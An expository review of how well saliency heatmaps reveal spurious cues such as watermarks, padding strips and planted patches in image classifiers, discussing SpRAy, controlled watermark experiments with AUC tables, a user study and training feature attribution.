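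The watermark can't account for most of the classifier's score on horses, because about four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Many of those pictures come from show-jumping events, and the heatmaps often marked the hurdles. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

The comparison is a weak test of the strong form of the claim about training data, because the two classifiers learned from different pictures. The network had trained on ImageNet and on a later edition of PASCAL VOC. The classifiers' designs probably mattered as well. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate numbers for each section of the picture, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use. It also received larger pictures, up to 480 pixels on the longer side, while the network received crops of 227 by 227 pixels, in which small lettering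 may have been illegible.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It computes a heatmap for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and shape, and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few pictures from each group.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the watermark, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. These probably formed separate groups because stretching the heatmaps to a common shape puts the watermark in different places. If so, SpRAy is best at finding cues with a fixed position and could miss a watermark whose position varied between pictures.

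SpRAy also revealed a cue that the researchers had missed when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needs square pictures, so the program that prepared them had padded non-square ones with strips that repeated the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. When the researchers filled the strips differently, the network's output changed considerably.

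This is the strongest case for using heatmaps to search for cues, because nobody had suspected the blue strips and an edit then confirmed that they mattered.

### One watermark and three training sets

If the heatmap method marked every tag, it would have marked the one in the horse pictures whether or not the classifier relied on it. The network's heatmaps in the horse study left the tag unmarked, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the two classifiers had different designs, and the researchers used different rules to compute their heatmaps.

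In February 2026, *Feature salience* described a more controlled test, with one small convolutional architecture and three training sets. The researchers added a pale, translucent watermark to some of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each had it, and in the third set, none did. For each training set, the researchers trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the pictures and five random starting points. The table gives their average AUC.

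| Trained on | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded pictures | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced pictures | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Pictures without watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The fall from 0.923 to 0.790 in the first row shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. They did better on pictures without any watermarks than on balanced ones, probably because the AUC depends only on how a network ranks the pictures. The watermark's absence shifts all the scores in roughly the same way when no picture has it, but when half of them do, the watermark can make a network rank a cat above a dog.

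The researchers then made heatmaps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all the picture's pixels. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all three kinds of network.

They tested integrated gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (epsilon and alpha-beta), deconvolution and Gradient SHAP. Deconvolution works backwards through the network and keeps only positive signals, and Gradient SHAP averages slopes at points between a reference image and the picture. For comparison, they also treated the output of a simple edge detector and the picture's own brightness as if they were heatmaps. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains.

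| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced training or training without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-beta | 54 | 3 | 17 |
| Edge detector | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 51 | 0 | 0 |

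The heatmaps assigned the watermark the most importance for the networks trained without watermarks. They assigned it only slightly more importance for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. If the heatmaps reflected what the networks had learned, the large numbers should be in the middle column.

The watermark affected the output even of the networks that had learned nothing about watermarks. Their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of the test pictures had it. A heatmap that marks the watermark may therefore be right about what the output of these networks depends on. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is stronger evidence against heatmaps, because the watermark made almost no difference to the accuracy of the balanced ones.

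Even a balanced network may use the watermark, however. Where the watermark covers a dog's ear, for example, the network might recognise the ear better by correcting for the added brightness. Statisticians call a feature that helps in this way, without itself predicting the label, a suppressor. A heatmap that marks the watermark would correctly show that the network uses it, but readers would be wrong to conclude that the network treats it as a spurious cue.

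### The effect of colour coding

To find out why the heatmaps highlighted the watermark, the researchers repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. This left the pictures' content unchanged, and the new networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of relevance propagation still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

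The formula for integrated gradients suggests an explanation. The score of pixel *i* is

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\times g_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value, $b_i$ is its value in the starting image, and $g_i$ is the average slope along the path between the two images. If the starting image is all zeros, a pixel's score is its own value times a slope. A pale watermark has high values under the usual coding and low values under the reversed one, so its scores can fall although the network uses it just as much. The epsilon version also multiplies pixel values by weights in the first layer. Part of the problem is therefore the choice of zero as the reference point, which a user can change.

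A second study used 30,000 COCO pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. In its confounded training set, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on this set relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced pictures.

Darkness and lightness were equally informative in the confounded set, so a faithful heatmap should give both more importance than normal lightness. Most methods gave the lightness values more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of which set the network was trained on. Only deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and light pictures, and only for networks trained on the confounded set.

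### What the absolute values leave out

The researchers took the absolute value of every score because they wanted to measure overall importance rather than evidence for a particular class. This discards the sign of each score, which matters here. In a confounded network, the watermark should count in favour of "dog" and against "cat". In a balanced network, some watermark pixels may push the answer towards "dog" and others towards "cat", with little effect overall.

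Suppose four parts of the watermark contribute 0.4 each to the log-odds of "dog" in one network, and 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4 in another. The average absolute importance is 0.4 in both. But the contributions sum to 1.6 in the first network and 0 in the second, so only the first network's answer depends on whether the watermark is there.

Signed scores for the difference between the two logits would therefore be a fairer test, for the same reasons that contrastive heatmaps were better at separating two bird species. With integrated gradients, the scores also have a useful property:

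$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(b),$$

where *f* can be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat". If the starting image *b* is the same photograph without the watermark, every pixel outside the watermark scores zero. The scores inside it add up to exactly the change in log-odds that adding the watermark causes. But anyone who has both versions of the photograph can get that number by running the network twice, without making a heatmap.

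The figure of 2% to 3% also understates the difference between the networks. Half of the heatmaps were for pictures without a watermark, where training made no visible difference. In the confounded and balanced networks, the watermark's presence explained 61% to 70% of the variation. Training explained roughly 5% to 10% of the remaining variation, which is still a small share.

*Feature salience* seems to have no published reply. Repeating the analysis with signed scores should be fairly easy, since the code is public. The study also left out Grad-CAM, which had clearly distinguished the object network from the scene network in Yang and Kim's experiment, so the result does not apply to every kind of heatmap.

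It does apply to a common way of using heatmaps. Someone who has only a single network and a heatmap of absolute values cannot take a marked watermark as proof that the network learned a spurious cue. Earlier work by members of the same group supports this. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, 2024) reports that popular methods often did no better than edge detectors or random scores at finding the features that mattered. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that current explanation methods are unfit for quality control. That is reasonable if a heatmap is used as proof, but too harsh if it is only used to suggest what to test, as it was with the blue strips.

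### When nobody knows what to look for

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tests whether heatmaps help people find a cue they don't already suspect. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

They checked whether each network relied on the planted cue without using heatmaps, by adding the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the class with the planted cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

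They then compared heatmaps of pictures containing the tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images. The table gives the results for dog breeds.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

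The heatmaps marked the tag about as clearly when the network ignored it as when it relied on it. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, where scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background.

A high similarity score may mean little by itself. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) found that in a simple artificial task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the same kind of measure, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. The comparison between the two kinds of network is more informative, and its result is consistent with that of the cat and dog experiment.

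The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not they knew about the possible cues. For normal classifiers, the median with heatmaps was 4.

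Heatmaps therefore made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty classifier. Only people who knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores gave it a median rating of 2. The heatmaps' effect was much weaker than in the husky experiment, but snow is an obvious cue, and people there could already suspect it from the classifier's two mistakes.

The researchers advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to choose pictures that contain it and compute heatmaps for the class it is supposed to indicate. This is sensible, but it requires the user to already suspect a cue. The choice of class is also part of the test, and a map of absolute importance leaves it out.

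Cardozo and colleagues suspected that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. They trained 200 small networks on artificial pictures of simple shapes, 100 that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network it came from, and tested it on heatmaps from 60 networks they had held back. When the heatmaps were made with integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it did almost as well with heatmaps of pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes.

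The heatmaps contained traces of the cue's effect on the network, but the classifier could recognise them only because it had trained on many networks with the same planted cue. A developer with one network and an unknown cue has no such examples. The traces may also reflect effects of training other than reliance on the cue. For instance, noise in the training pictures could change a network's filters even if the noise has little influence on the network's answer.

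### A patch that is missing from the picture

A heatmap of a test picture has a more basic limitation when a missing cue causes the mistake. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network trained on pictures of sheep with a red square added in the bottom right corner. The network learned to use the square, and often labelled sheep in the unaltered test pictures as cows.

For one of these sheep, Grad-CAM mostly marked the animal. The missing square explained the error, but no map of the test picture could show it. At most, a map could mark the empty corner, and a viewer could not know what should have been there. In the confounded networks of *Feature salience*, the missing watermark was evidence for "cat", yet the methods gave only average importance to the area where the watermark would have been.

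Training feature attribution looks for the explanation in the training pictures instead. For each training picture, it computes how the network's weights would change if the network trained on that picture once more. It does the same for the test picture and compares the two directions:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on each picture and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If *S* is positive, another training step on the training picture should also reduce the loss on the test picture. If it is negative, the step should increase it. The method then takes the slope of *S* with respect to each pixel of the training picture, which gives a heatmap of the training picture for that particular test picture.

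For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap marked the square. From this, the researchers could tell what the network had learned and from which pictures.

They also tested whether the marked pixels matter. They took pairs of training and test pictures from CIFAR-10, kept only the top-scoring pixels of the training picture, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network for one more step. With 20% of the pixels kept, the loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average. With a random 20%, it rose by 0.083. The difference was clear when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, and faded when they kept more.

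This is evidence that the method describes what one more training step would do to a trained network. It is weaker evidence about how the network came to rely on the pixels, because the slopes at the end of training may differ from those at the beginning.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on pictures of dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highest-scoring training pixels lay inside the patch. Heatmaps should mark the patch more as networks rely on it more, but the increase may be partly because more of the training pictures contained a patch. A useful control would be to put the patch on equal shares of all three classes. If the heatmaps still marked it, they would have the same weakness as the heatmaps of the cats and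 dogs.

### From a marked region to a tested cue

By itself, a heatmap shows only which pixels of one picture a certain calculation scored highly. It can suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, especially when many maps of the same class mark the same place, but it doesn't show that the network relies on that cue or ignores unmarked regions.

Showing that a classifier relies on a cue requires editing the image. For the horse pictures, the next step would be to remove the tag from every photograph that has one, add it to many photographs of other things, and count how often the classifier's answer changes. Adding different lettering of the same size to other pictures would show whether the classifier responds to this tag or to any writing in the corner. If the cue is missing from the test picture, as the red square is, the useful edit is to add it.

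As with the snow, only retraining could show whether the training data caused the reliance on the tag. The test would be to put the tag on a fifth of the pictures in every class, train the same Fisher vector classifier again, and repeat the edits. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not do this. If the new classifier ignored the tag, the tag's uneven distribution across classes must have caused the original reliance, though the new classifier might depend more on the hurdles.

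The cat and dog experiment comes close to this with a different watermark. The confounded and balanced networks had the same architecture and were trained on pictures of the same animals, and only the distribution of the watermark differed. Balancing the watermark reduced the gap in AUC between confounded and balanced test pictures from 0.133 to 0.001. This is strong evidence, obtained without heatmaps, that the training data caused the reliance on the watermark.
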